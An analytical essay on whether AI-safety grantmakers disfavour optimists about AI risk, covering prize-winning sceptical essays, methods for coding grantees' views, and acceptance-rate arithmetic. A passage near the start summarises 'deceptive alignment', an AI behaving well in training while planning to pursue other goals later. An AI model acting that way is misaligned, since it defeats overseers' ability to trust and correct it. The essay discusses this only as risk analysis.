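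Pope won the other first prize for arguing that the rapid rise of humans is no precedent for a sharp left turn in AI. Evolution shaped people's abilities only indirectly, through genes that affect how a brain learns, and for most of prehistory nearly everything a person learned died with them. Once culture let people pass on what they learned, human abilities rose quickly without much change in the genes. Pope argued that AI developers can't produce a jump in the same way, because they already train a network's abilities directly and give it much of what humanity has written.

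One of the second prizes, worth $37,500 each, went to David Wheaton, who put the chance of "deceptive alignment" below 1% by default. In deceptive alignment, an AI behaves well in training only because it plans to pursue other goals later. To form such a plan, it would need long-term goals of its own and an understanding that it was being trained. Wheaton expected a model to learn what its trainers wanted before it had either, and he expected training to then steer it towards wanting the same thing.

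The doubters on the funder's list disagree with one another as well as with the funder. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe or takeover from how often roughly comparable events have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method. They say we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

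Michael Cohen and Alex Bates each won $25,000. Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people probably doesn't pose an existential threat, because a good imitator does what a person would do. Someone could accept this and still be very afraid of AI trained in other ways.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates looked at what happens when a forecaster multiplies several very uncertain probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and we think the chance of each is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The average risk is 6.5%, but almost all of that comes from the one case in four where both chances are 50% and the risk is 25%. In the other three cases the risk is 0.5% or less. Bates applied similar reasoning to out-of-control AI, gave a best estimate of 1.6%, and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

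Schukraft said the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays. In some cases they admired a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and he thought a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners.

Some readers were still unhappy. One was upset because the results made the funder look less worried about AI just when the problem had become most urgent. Another had already published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay and couldn't see why the judges rated it so highly. Schukraft replied that the contest had asked for the best challenges to the funder's views, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the funder, and that the essays hadn't changed the judges' views very much. These readers thought the funder was being too kind to doubters, and critics of its supposed bias rarely mention this kind of pressure.

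Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, estimated the risk of human extinction and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Open Philanthropy called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

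The funder had not paid specifically for the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended two grants to the institute, worth $6.3 million over three years. That is 21 times as much as the contest and the separate prize combined. The grants came after the tournament ended and well before the prize, so they can't have been a response to the published report, though the funder's staff may have known roughly what the findings would be. The institute's job is to measure opinions, and the grants don't show that the people who run it are doubters.

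Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* records the six contest prizes as a single grant of $225,000. Someone counting database entries would therefore count one grant, though eight people won money for challenging the funder.

### How far a few cases can take the argument

The payments to Belrose and Pope show that safety-aligned funders have given money to AI optimists. Pope is clearly an optimist, since he told Oregon State University that he puts the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. But serious critics usually claim only that optimists have a harder time getting funded, and a handful of grants is compatible with that. A funder that accepted half of its pessimistic applicants and only one in twenty equally good optimists would still have funded a few optimists after several years.

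These are also cases that people went looking for. Belrose, Hanson, Narayanan and the contest account for four entries, while the Navigating Transformative AI fund had made more than 480 grants by March 2026. This count leaves open what the other grantees believe, so it doesn't show that doubters make up less than 1% of the total. Luke Muehlhauser has claimed that hundreds of the grantees disagree with the funder.

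The purpose of the grants also matters. Open Philanthropy wants better ways to see inside neural networks, whether or not the person developing them expects a catastrophe. If Belrose finds a reliable way to tell what a model is planning, pessimists can use it too. Narayanan's benchmark is similar, since its results could support either the fear that AI will soon automate AI research or the view that this fear is overblown. These grants are good evidence against viewpoint bias, but they provide very little evidence about whether the funder would pay someone for four years to argue that most of its AI grants are unnecessary.

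Open Philanthropy paid for such arguments through its contest, but on much worse terms than the Long-Term Future Fund offered Turner. Pope's $50,000 would cover less than three months at Turner's rate. Entrants had to write before knowing whether they would be paid, and 129 of the 135 submissions won nothing. A contest can't support sceptics who need a job or a university place, although it can reward those who already have one. Because Open Philanthropy had explicitly asked for challenges to its views, the results also don't reveal how its staff respond to an ordinary, uninvited grant proposal from a sceptic.

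Hanson's grant is probably the best evidence among these cases, even though it was only about a tenth the size of Belrose's. The funder said publicly that Hanson rejected an important part of its thinking, and it paid for three years of work based on his view instead. A similar document showing that a grantmaker rejected a good proposal because its author was an optimist would prove viewpoint bias in that case just as firmly, and no number of grants to optimists could prove that this never happens.

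Hanson's grant also dates from 2016, when the funder's AI programme was new. It shows what Karnofsky and a few colleagues were willing to fund then, but it is weak evidence about what a much larger organisation does in 2026. More recent examples will be harder to find now that the funder no longer publishes summaries like the one that named Belrose.

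## Coding grantees by their views

A few well-known examples can't show what share of a funder's grantees are AI optimists. To find out, someone would have to label every recipient on the funder's grant list by opinion, which social scientists call coding. Nobody seems to have published such a count for AI safety. Campos and Schiff describe the field's overall culture, and warn that broad descriptions like theirs mischaracterise many of the people in it. An Open Philanthropy employee once posted a "convenience sample" of staff and grantees criticising AI companies, but criticising AI companies is different from being optimistic about extinction risk. The employee also had to withdraw two of the names because Open Philanthropy had never funded the publication they wrote for.

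### Whose opinion, and about what

The coder first has to decide who counts as the grantee. The $2.6 million that supported Nora Belrose's interpretability research went to EleutherAI, an institution with no obvious opinion. The coder could count EleutherAI as the grantee, or Belrose, an optimist who led the project, or Belrose and the unknown number of people Belrose hired.

A test for viewpoint bias should usually code the project leader's views, because the funder's staff could have read that person's essays before deciding. This works less well for large organisations. Geoffrey Irving's opinions, for example, are a poor guide to the opinions of everyone Resolution will employ with its $160 million.

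The coder also needs a cut-off for "very unlikely". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 22 forecasters and experts tried to work out why they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Almost any cut-off between those figures would separate the two groups, but several people in this debate have estimates that lie between them. Belrose's estimate of 1% would count as "very unlikely" if the cut-off were "1% or less", but not if it were "below 1%".

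The wording of the question can matter even more. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, including Belrose, who gave about a 1% chance of an AI takeover and about a 5% chance of permanent extreme inequality. Researchers often define an "existential catastrophe" as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could include that kind of inequality. Belrose is therefore an optimist about takeover but might put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 6%. Deadlines also cause trouble, because anyone who expects human-level AI to take more than a century, as Robin Hanson did in 2019, should give a tiny chance of catastrophe by 2100 whatever they expect afterwards.

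People's opinions about AI come in bundles to some extent, which makes grantees easier to code. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and they tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could just turn off a misbehaving system. People in the other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

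These bundles are too loose for coding individuals, though. Field's map of the clusters links beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25, which is almost useless for guessing what a particular person thinks. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, so the pattern among grantees could be different.

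A grantee's views on policy are also a poor guide to whether they are an AI optimist. Alexander Turner told McLean that he would prefer AI to progress more slowly, but opposed proposals for a pause because he thought the fears behind them were baseless. A careful coder would record views on extinction or takeover risk, timelines, the difficulty of alignment and policy separately, and use only those on extinction or takeover risk to decide who is an AI optimist.

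### Evidence, dates and weights

Most grantees have never published an estimate of extinction risk. McLean did the interviews partly because many opinions in the field "exist only in people's heads", but even the interviews didn't reveal everyone's view. Seven of the 17 people accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean warns against assuming that people who didn't express a view disagree with it, so the other eight could accept or reject it. The share who reject the story could be anywhere from 12% to 59%.

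Indirect evidence is a weak way for coders to fill gaps like these. Many prominent researchers signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Signing it shows concern, but someone who puts the risk at 1% could consistently sign it. Working for a safety organisation is even weaker evidence, because people take jobs for many reasons.

The coder then has to choose the date at which to measure a grantee's views. A funder can discriminate only against opinions it knows or suspects, so the best evidence is the latest statement the grantee made before the award. Oddly, a coder who accepts only numerical estimates would have to code Belrose as unknown, because the 1% figure came out at about the time of the grant.

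Turner is harder to classify. In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund paid him to study when AI systems would seek power. He later told McLean that many of the assumptions behind the takeover story no longer held, and that if an AI did take over, it would be because a person had asked it to. McLean's interviews ran from March 2023 to February 2024, so Turner may have said this before or after the fund approved his $220,000 grant in April 2023.

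Another problem with statements made after an award is that the grant may have changed the person's mind. Suppose a funder supports ten undecided students, and after two years among worried colleagues, eight of them are worried too. A coder who reads their current blog posts will conclude that the funder picks pessimists.

Finally, the coder can count grants or add up dollars. The database entries for Belrose, Hanson, Arvind Narayanan and the AI Worldviews Contest total about $4.0 million. If the coder reclassifies Belrose as an unknown, the doubters lose a quarter of their entries but two-thirds of their money. It makes sense to publish both figures, since a dollar total can depend heavily on one difficult judgement.

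### How a total can be right when the names are wrong

Suppose a funder has 200 grantees and 20 of them are optimists. The coder recognises 60% of the optimists (12 people) and mistakenly labels 5% of the other 180 as optimists (nine people). The published total of 21 is almost exactly right, even though it includes nine people who aren't optimists and omits eight who are.

The total is correct only by chance. The same coder would count ten optimists if the funder had none, and 43 if it had 60. Funders that differ greatly in how many optimists they support will therefore look more alike than they are.

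Mislabelled grantees also distort any comparison between the groups. Suppose the funder gives optimists $100,000 on average and everyone else $200,000. The 21 people labelled as optimists will average about $143,000, because nearly half of them aren't optimists, and the rest will average about $196,000. The measured ratio is then less than 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, so a critic who correctly described the funder's bias would seem to have exaggerated it.

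A researcher who knows how often the coder makes each kind of mistake can correct the total. If the coder labels a share *q* of all grantees as optimists, catches a share *s* of the real ones and wrongly labels a share *f* of the others, then:

true share = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In this example, the corrected share is (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 10%, which is correct. To find *s* and *f*, the researcher would have to learn the real opinions of a random sample of grantees, probably by asking them. The correction still wouldn't show which nine of the 21 names were coded wrongly.

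### Grantees with no known view

Missing opinions can distort the estimated share of optimists far more than coding mistakes can. Suppose a more cautious coder labels ten of the 200 grantees as optimists and 60 as pessimists, and can't find evidence for the other 130. The true share of optimists is 5% if none of the 130 are optimists and 70% if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is so wide that a critic and a defender could each pick a figure that suited them.

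One simple option is to leave out the grantees whose views are unknown and report ten out of 70, or 14%. This assumes that people who say nothing about extinction hold the same mix of views as people who write about it, which seems doubtful. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny has less reason to write about it, and an optimist funded by safety grants may prefer to keep that view private. Both would make 14% too low, but optimists who vocally disagree with their own field are easy to find, which would make it too high.

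A better approach is to contact a random sample of the 130. If 40 of them answered and eight were optimists, the best estimate for the whole list would be 18%, with a range of about 10% to 26%. That is still wide, but much narrower than 5% to 70%. But few people may answer. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. At that rate, contacting 40 people would produce about four replies, probably not from typical people.

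### Safeguards

The coder should write the rules in a codebook before looking anyone up. It should specify the unit, the question, the cut-off and the dates, and how to handle someone who has given two different estimates or was obviously joking. Otherwise the coder can too easily settle hard cases in whichever way suits their own view of the funder.

Coders also shouldn't know who received money. A coder who knows that Open Philanthropy paid someone may read an ambiguous remark as pessimistic, because people expect its grantees to be pessimistic. One remedy is to mix grantees with similar researchers whom the funder didn't support, and remove any mention of funding from the quotations. This won't work for famous people. The comparison group also isn't a substitute for a list of everyone who applied.

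At least two people should code the same grantees independently, and simple agreement between them is a misleading measure of success. Suppose each labels 20 of the 200 as optimists, but they have only ten names in common. They also agree on 170 people who aren't optimists, so they agree on 90% of the list, which sounds excellent. But two coders who each picked 20 names at random would agree about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures how far the coders improve on chance:

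kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A high kappa would show that the coders apply the rules in the same way, but they could still be wrong. For example, two coders who both assume that everyone at a safety organisation is a pessimist will agree very often.

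The published results should include the number of grantees coded as unknown and, for each label, the dated quotation that supports it. Grantees could then correct mistakes about themselves, and critics could try a different cut-off.

### Sorting real grants

People have coded grants on a large scale by subject, which is easier to code than opinion. One Effective Altruism Forum user sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations by cause after a brief look at the websites of 89 organisations. Some did several kinds of work, so the user calculated a minimum for each cause from the clear cases and a maximum that included the doubtful ones. AI safety and other AI work received between $28.2 million and $30.6 million out of $34.2 million.

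The doubtful cases hardly matter for AI, which gets more than 80% of the money either way. But the range for global catastrophic risks other than AI and biological threats is $30,000 to $292,000, almost a tenfold difference. AI optimists are probably a small category too, so a few doubtful cases could multiply their share or reduce it to almost nothing. The user also considered only the last two years of each organisation's work, because many had recently switched to AI.

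Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on about three million grants a year, codes them mainly with software. According to Candid's *Grants data fact sheet*, one program looks for phrases that match its categories, and then a machine-learning model assigns codes based on how staff have coded other grants. Staff read only about 25,000 grants a year, less than 1% of the total, and can apply a label only if the text contains evidence for it. For instance, they can't label a grant to a mostly Black community as serving Black people unless the description mentions that population.

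That rule would suit a count of optimists well, but another of Candid's rules would badly distort it. When a description is too vague to code, Candid gives the grant the same label as the organisation that received it. This is reasonable for subjects, since a grant to a hospital is probably about health, but it would give Narayanan whatever opinion a coder had assigned to Princeton. Candid has no category for grantees' opinions, so its data can't be used for this count anyway.

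The most instructive case is political. In October 2024, Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on National Science Foundation grants that they said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" ideas. They searched the project descriptions for 699 keywords and phrases and then narrowed the results:

| Step | Grants left |
|---|---|
| All grants examined | 32,198 |
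| Keep those with a keyword | 29,099 |
| Drop those with only one | 25,981 |
| Apply a formula that looks for whole phrases, such as "cultural bias" | 12,295 |
| Again drop those with only one keyword or phrase | 6,580 |
| Remove scientific uses of words such as "black" and "barrier" | 3,514 |
| Read 1,461 individually and remove 31 | 3,483 |

The keywords were so broad that 90% of all the grants contained at least one. The staff rejected only 2% of the grants they read individually, which suggests that the earlier steps had worked. But Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* reports an hour-long outside review of 100 random grants from the list, in which 40 fitted the description, 20 were borderline and 40 didn't fit.

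This was one person's judgement, and with a sample of 100, the true share of grants that didn't fit could easily be 30% or 50%. The committee's staff had also read a different selection, which included every grant over $1 million. Still, the gap between 2% and 40% is large and shows why a second, independent coder matters.

ProPublica found similar errors. A study of how mint plants evolved had apparently made the list because its description applied "diversify" to plants and "female" to a young scientist on the team. Another project used "POC" to mean "point of care", not "people of color". Neither check examined the 28,715 grants that the committee had left off its list, so nobody knows how many of them belonged on it. Without that number, the correction formula can't produce a reliable total.

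Most of the errors Astral Codex Ten found involved grants with a single sentence about helping women or minorities, which the blogger suspected scientists had added to please the funder. People who apply for AI safety grants have a similar reason to mention catastrophic risk, whatever they privately think of it. Funders also write some of the text. One flood-prevention project seems to have made the committee's list because of the National Science Foundation's own standard wording. Open Philanthropy wrote its own grant summaries, so anyone who searched them for keywords would attribute the funder's worries to the grantees.

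### What a language model would change

A language model can easily tell whether "POC" means "point of care" or "person of colour", but the question it is given must still be clear. In 2025 staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, pasted descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT. *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cancel Hundreds of Millions in Humanities Grants* quotes their prompt, which included the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" but did not define DEI. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants.

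The American Historical Association (2026), which sued over the cuts, says agency leaders conceded that some of the flagged grants, including grants for heating and ventilation, had no connection with DEI. A federal judge ruled the cancellations unlawful in May 2026. A better model might have avoided the worst mistakes, but almost anything can "relate at all" to a vague idea, and asking whether a grantee is "worried about AI" would cause the same problem.

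With a good codebook, a model could search the papers, blog posts and podcast transcripts of several hundred grantees for statements about extinction or takeover, and date each one. If the researcher changed the cut-off, it could recode everyone in minutes. ProPublica used a model in roughly this way to pick out grants that looked unrelated to the committee's themes, and its reporters then read the full summaries themselves.

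Running the model twice wouldn't replace a second coder, because it could make the same mistake both times. It may also identify a well-known person from an anonymous quotation and draw on information about who funded them. The researcher would need people to check a random sample of grantees, including some the model hadn't labelled as optimists. When a grantee has never expressed an opinion in public, the model's label would only be a guess based on things like their employer or friends, so someone would still have to ask the grantee.

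## Rejected applications and the arithmetic of acceptance

Critics say that AI optimists have a worse chance of getting a grant, but nobody can work out that chance without knowing how many optimists applied. Even if someone coded every grantee correctly, the result would show only the optimists' share of a funder's grants, such as 5%.

### One list, three applicant pools

A group's acceptance rate is the share of its applications that the funder accepts. A simple identity connects acceptance rates to the list of grantees: the odds of optimists among grantees equal their odds among applicants times the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates. In symbols:

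*g* / *G* = (*a* / *A*) × (*r* / *R*)

Here *g* is the number of grants to optimists, *a* is the number of applications from optimists, and *r* is their acceptance rate. *G*, *A* and *R* are the same quantities for everyone else. The identity holds for any funder, biased or not, because a group's grants equal its applications multiplied by its acceptance rate.

A list of winners supplies *g* and *G* but none of the other four numbers. Take a funder that receives 1,000 applications and makes 100 grants, five of them to optimists. The odds of optimists among its grantees are 5 to 95, or 0.053. At least three very different applicant pools could have produced that list:

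| Optimists who applied | Their odds among applicants | Optimists' acceptance rate | Everyone else's acceptance rate | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.053 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 2.5% | 11.9% | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 25% | 9.7% | 2.6 |

The public list is the same whether 20, 50 or 200 optimists applied. If 50 applied, optimists and other applicants had the same chance of a grant. If 200 applied, an optimist had about a fifth of anyone else's chance, and if only 20 applied, an optimist's chance was more than two and a half times as good.

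It barely helps if the funder also publishes the total number of applications. We would know that the overall acceptance rate was 10%, but anywhere from five to 905 optimists could have applied, so their acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 100%.

Anyone who infers from this list that optimists did worse is therefore assuming that optimists made up more than 5% of the applicants. A survey showing that a third of AI researchers are optimists wouldn't establish this, since most of those optimists may never have applied.

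### Why the rates themselves can mislead

Suppose the funder opens its files and we learn that ten optimists applied and all ten were rejected. If the funder accepts 10% of applications and each decision is independent, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten would be rejected even without bias. It would take 29 rejections in a row for that probability to fall below 5%.

Larger numbers help, but less than one might expect. If 50 optimists applied, a fair funder with a 10% acceptance rate would accept five on average, but would accept two or fewer about 11% of the time. A funder that halved optimists' chances would do so about 54% of the time. Accepting two of 50 optimists would therefore be a good reason to look more closely at the funder, but a weak basis for a public accusation.

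A gap too large to be due to chance might still not be due to bias. In the earlier case, 200 optimists applied and only five (2.5%) got grants. If 158 of them proposed work the funder doesn't pay for, such as speeding up drug discovery, then 42 proposals were within its scope. Five grants out of 42 is 11.9%, the same success rate as everyone else's. A difference in the quality of the proposals could also produce the gap.

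Equal success rates can also hide bias. In the case where 50 optimists applied, both groups succeeded 10% of the time. But perhaps ten of the optimists' proposals met the funder's usual standard, and the staff rejected five of those because of the applicants' opinions. If 95 of the other 950 applicants met the standard and all got grants, the staff rejected half of the good proposals from optimists and none of the good ones from anyone else. Optimists could easily have a larger share of good proposals if they expected a hostile reception and applied only when their plans were unusually strong.

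### Acceptance rates that funders have published

The Long-Term Future Fund has published the most useful figures of any funder in this debate. Bergal and colleagues report that it accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections (applications turned down without a full evaluation). The two rates imply that the fund desk-rejected about a quarter of its applications.

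Which rate is better depends on where we expect to find bias. If the desk rejections were nearly all spam or requests from charities with no connection to the long-term future, including them only makes the comparison less informative. But if a manager rejected an optimist's application on seeing the name, the 50.0% figure would omit that rejection.

The number of applications is uncertain. The fund says it received an average of 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or about 1,190 over the period. But 327 grants at an acceptance rate of 37.4% imply only about 870 applications. The managers may have excluded some that were undecided, withdrawn or on hold. With 1,190 applications, the acceptance rate would be a little over 27%.

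The fund then became much more selective. According to Zhang and colleagues, it accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%) between May 2023 and March 2024, or 23.7% excluding desk rejections. Money had become scarcer, and the fund had raised its standard at the end of 2022. By the fund's own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have fallen short of the new standard.

This change can mislead anyone who pools several years of data. Suppose the fund treated optimists and everyone else identically throughout, but only a fifth of the optimists applied in the earlier period, compared with four-fifths of everyone else. The optimists' overall acceptance rate would be 23% and everyone else's 34%.

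The change also affects how suspicious we should be of a run of rejections. Without bias, ten optimists would all be rejected less than 1% of the time at the earlier rate, but about 12% of the time at the later one.

Outsiders can't classify all the fund's applicants because it doesn't name the people it rejects. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* lists proposals that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected over six months, but fictionalises them so that readers can't recognise anyone. The fund's managers could do the study themselves, or let a researcher do it under a confidentiality agreement. If 5% of the 825 applicants, or about 41 people, were optimists, a fair fund would have accepted about eight of them, and three or fewer only about 3% of the time. The study could therefore detect severe bias, though probably not mild bias.

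Manifund quotes the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as saying that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. These are quick grants from about 40 people who each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and receiving one guarantees a place in the next main round. The 95% describes applications that reached the evaluators, so it isn't an acceptance rate. We can't use it to work out how many other applications all 40 people turned down, and an optimist among those applicants would probably not be counted in the figure.

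Several recent programmes have had far lower acceptance rates than the Long-Term Future Fund. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with several companies and philanthropies, and reports that the first round received more than 800 applications. The project shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grantmaking.ai, a new platform housed under Manifund, ran a $1 million round in 2026 for projects that reduce existential risk from AI. The Corrigibility Research Fund, also new in 2026, pays for research on building AI that helps people notice and correct its flaws. ACX Grants, the blog Astral Codex Ten's grant programme, covers many subjects besides AI.

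| Programme | Applications | Funded | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | Not stated | 327 | 37.4% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19.3% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round, 2026 | More than 100 | 8 | Under 8% |
| Alignment Project, first round | More than 800 | 60 | Under 8% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
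| Grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |

When a programme rejects more than nine in ten applicants, most rejected optimists will have lost out for ordinary reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) explains that the evaluators sometimes couldn't investigate an idea deeply enough, had conflicts of interest, or ran out of money. Other ideas were good but "not a match for our particular grantmaking philosophy". That last reason could cover a sensible scope rule or a dislike of the applicant's opinions, and an outsider who hasn't seen the applications can't tell which.

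None of these figures comes from Coefficient Giving. An acceptance rate would describe only part of its work, because it seeks out most of its grantees itself.

### Grantmaking.ai

Grantmaking.ai is the closest thing in AI safety to an open applicant pool with a clear set of decisions. *We're building grantmaking.ai* described its founders' plan to make every application, review and decision public. When applications opened, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* told applicants that their proposals would be "mostly public" but that they could keep certain sensitive details private.

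A researcher could identify most of the 581 applicants and look up what they had said about extinction before they applied. The winners are easy to find because Manifund lists payments by project.

An optimist's proposal could have fit the round's scope. Proposals had to help reduce existential risk, but according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, Gavin Leech, one of the three reviewers, was looking for "critiques, critiques of critiques" and "weird maybe-cool ideas". A good essay arguing that a popular fear is mistaken might well have appealed to him.

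We could learn little from the final awards, though. If 5% of the applicants were optimists, there were about 29 of them, and a fair process would have funded one or two on average and none 18% of the time.

The earlier stages would be much more informative. Manifund reports that the reviewers endorsed 91 projects and screened out 143. A fair process would have endorsed four or five of the 29 optimists, with less than a 1% chance of endorsing none. A coder who didn't know the results could also read the 143 screened-out applications and judge whether each was really out of scope. If the coder often disagreed with the reviewers about optimists but rarely about anyone else, that would be far better evidence of bias than a count of the 33 winners.

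The reviewers' judgements weren't fully independent, however, because reviewers could see one another's private scores. The organisers considered hiding the scores but decided not to for this round. If one reviewer disliked an applicant's opinions and gave a low score, the others may have lowered theirs too.

### Manifund

Proposals on Manifund's main platform are public whether or not anyone funds them. Manifund counts 520 funded projects, which have received $18 million. Applicants can seek money for any public-benefit project that a US charity can legally support. Each applicant sets a minimum amount and a deadline, and gets the money only if donors together offer at least that much by the deadline.

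A researcher could collect every AI proposal from a given year, code each applicant as an optimist or not, and compare how often the two groups reached their funding minimums. They could also compare what share of its minimum each project raised, because a project that reached 90% is very different from one that raised nothing.

A proposal can fail on Manifund without anyone rejecting it. A traditional fund has someone whose job is to read the application and decide, but on Manifund, quite possibly nobody with a large budget ever opened the page. A study of these outcomes would measure how much optimists appealed to a scattered group of donors, which depends partly on how well known the optimists were. There might be no particular person to accuse of bias.

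The researcher should also separate open proposals from grants that began in private. When Manifund launched its regranting programme, it expected most of the programme's grants to start with a conversation between the regrantor and the recipient. The project page for such a grant would look like a successful application, although the project may never have competed with open proposals. Counting these pages as applications would exaggerate the success of people who already knew a regrantor.

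Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers 331 grants to 201 projects from 22 regrantors, with their reasons. A regrantor who supported someone despite thinking them far too relaxed about AI might say so. But regrantors write explanations only for the grants they make, and they don't have to explain why they passed over everyone else.

Generalising from Manifund to the larger funders would be risky. A member of its team once described it as less "doom-y" than some of its critics on LessWrong, so optimists might do well there and still do badly elsewhere.

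Combining Manifund's proposals with other pools would also risk counting some applications more than once. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders evaluate applications together, imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund. An optimist could be rejected on one site and funded on another for the same proposal, so a researcher would need to match applicants across sites before calculating an overall acceptance rate.

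### The Corrigibility Research Fund

Most applicants to the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round haven't been publicly named, but its sole manager, Max Harms, has described the pool in unusual detail. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* names the eight winning applications, which received $132,000, and nine "honorable mentions" that received nothing. A researcher could code these applicants for AI optimism, but 17 applications are far too few to compare acceptance rates, and they are the ones Harms liked. If Harms had dismissed any optimists unfairly, they would probably be among the 80 or more unnamed applicants.

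Harms could do a better study from the full files. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms reports using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to estimate the applicants' sex and region. It classed about 85% as male and 43% as North American. Harms could code their opinions about AI risk similarly and publish the totals without naming anyone. Harms initially rated about a quarter of the applicants as promising or very promising, so it would make sense to compare those ratings as well as the eight awards.

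The fund's published criteria also come close to penalising an optimistic conclusion. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) warns that work presenting corrigibility in an "overly rosy" way is less likely to get funding, because it might create a false sense of security. Harms adds in a footnote that applicants shouldn't distort their views "towards doom" and that insight matters much more than tone. The announcement also welcomes arguments against Harms's own approach. The warning is about one line of research rather than the chance of extinction, so it isn't a rule against AI optimists. But an optimist who expected to find corrigibility easy to achieve would have some reason to worry.

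Harms, who was very worried about fraud, also considers applicants' histories, since someone with a record of caring about alignment and doing good work seems less likely to be a fraud. This could put an optimist who was new to the field at a disadvantage even if Harms knew nothing about their opinions. Harms acknowledges that favouring known people makes the field insular, and tried to support outsiders. Several winners were new to AI safety.

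The same post shows how hard it is to decide whether two proposals are equally good. Harms and Claude each rated 93 applications, and in 21% of cases they disagreed about whether the applicant was promising. After a second look at the same proposals, Harms adopted Claude's opinion in about 13% of all cases. Any study comparing optimists with equally good pessimists will have to allow for at least this much noise, even if the grantmakers are honest.

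It isn't always clear what counts as an application. Several of the eight winners first sent Harms weaker proposals, then sent better ones after getting feedback. Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu's first submission was "pretty marginal", but Harms encouraged them to think harder about corrigibility and then gave them $20,000. A researcher could count that as one success, or as one failure and one success. A grantmaker could also favour people by giving them more help before the deadline, and a comparison of final proposals wouldn't show this.

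Outsiders may be able to learn more from the second round, which closed to applications on 31 October 2026. Harms moved it to Lightcone Commons and told applicants to treat everything they submitted as public. They could apply privately by email, but Harms warned that asking for privacy would count slightly against them.

### Why funders keep rejections private

Most funders have sensible reasons for not naming the people they turn down, since applicants usually expect a rejection to stay private. When a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked a grantmaker for a list of runners-up, the grantmaker wasn't comfortable publishing it without first checking with the runners-up, but suggested that future application forms could include a box for people who didn't mind being named.

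A box like that would help, but it would produce a biased sample. People who were proud of their proposals would be more likely to tick it. So would optimists who expected to be rejected and wanted the public to see what the funder had turned down.

Public applications can also harm people's careers. In the discussion of Manifund's regranting programme, one commenter pointed out that this risk is much greater for someone with an unusual name, who is easier to find with a search engine, than for a John Smith. Manifund accepts that its approach doesn't suit everyone and has told people with sensitive projects to apply to funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund instead. Its applicant pool therefore leaves out many of the people who care most about privacy.

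Manifund and EA Funds have discussed working together, and their notes, *Caleb Austin on Manifund processing EA Funds*, describe making everything public from the start as "a pretty big change" for applicants. One option was to keep EA Funds' existing form and add the public material only after the fund had decided to make a grant. That would protect applicants, but it would give the public another list of only successful applications.

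Explaining rejections has drawbacks. Harms worries that publishing detailed criteria teaches applicants to imitate what the funder wants, but decided that the openness was worth it. Explanations also take time, which is scarce for a small fund with hundreds of applications.

None of these reasons depends on what the applicant thinks about AI, and a fair funder would find them as persuasive as a biased one would, so secrecy about rejections is almost no evidence of bias.

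Funders could reveal much more without naming applicants. New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which pays for academic research, publishes the number of proposals in each research area, along with data on gender and ethnicity. A safety-aligned funder could publish a similar table comparing AI optimists with other applicants. It would first have to find out what applicants believed, preferably by having an independent researcher ask them after the funding decisions. Few people would disclose their optimism on the application form if they thought it would hurt their chances.

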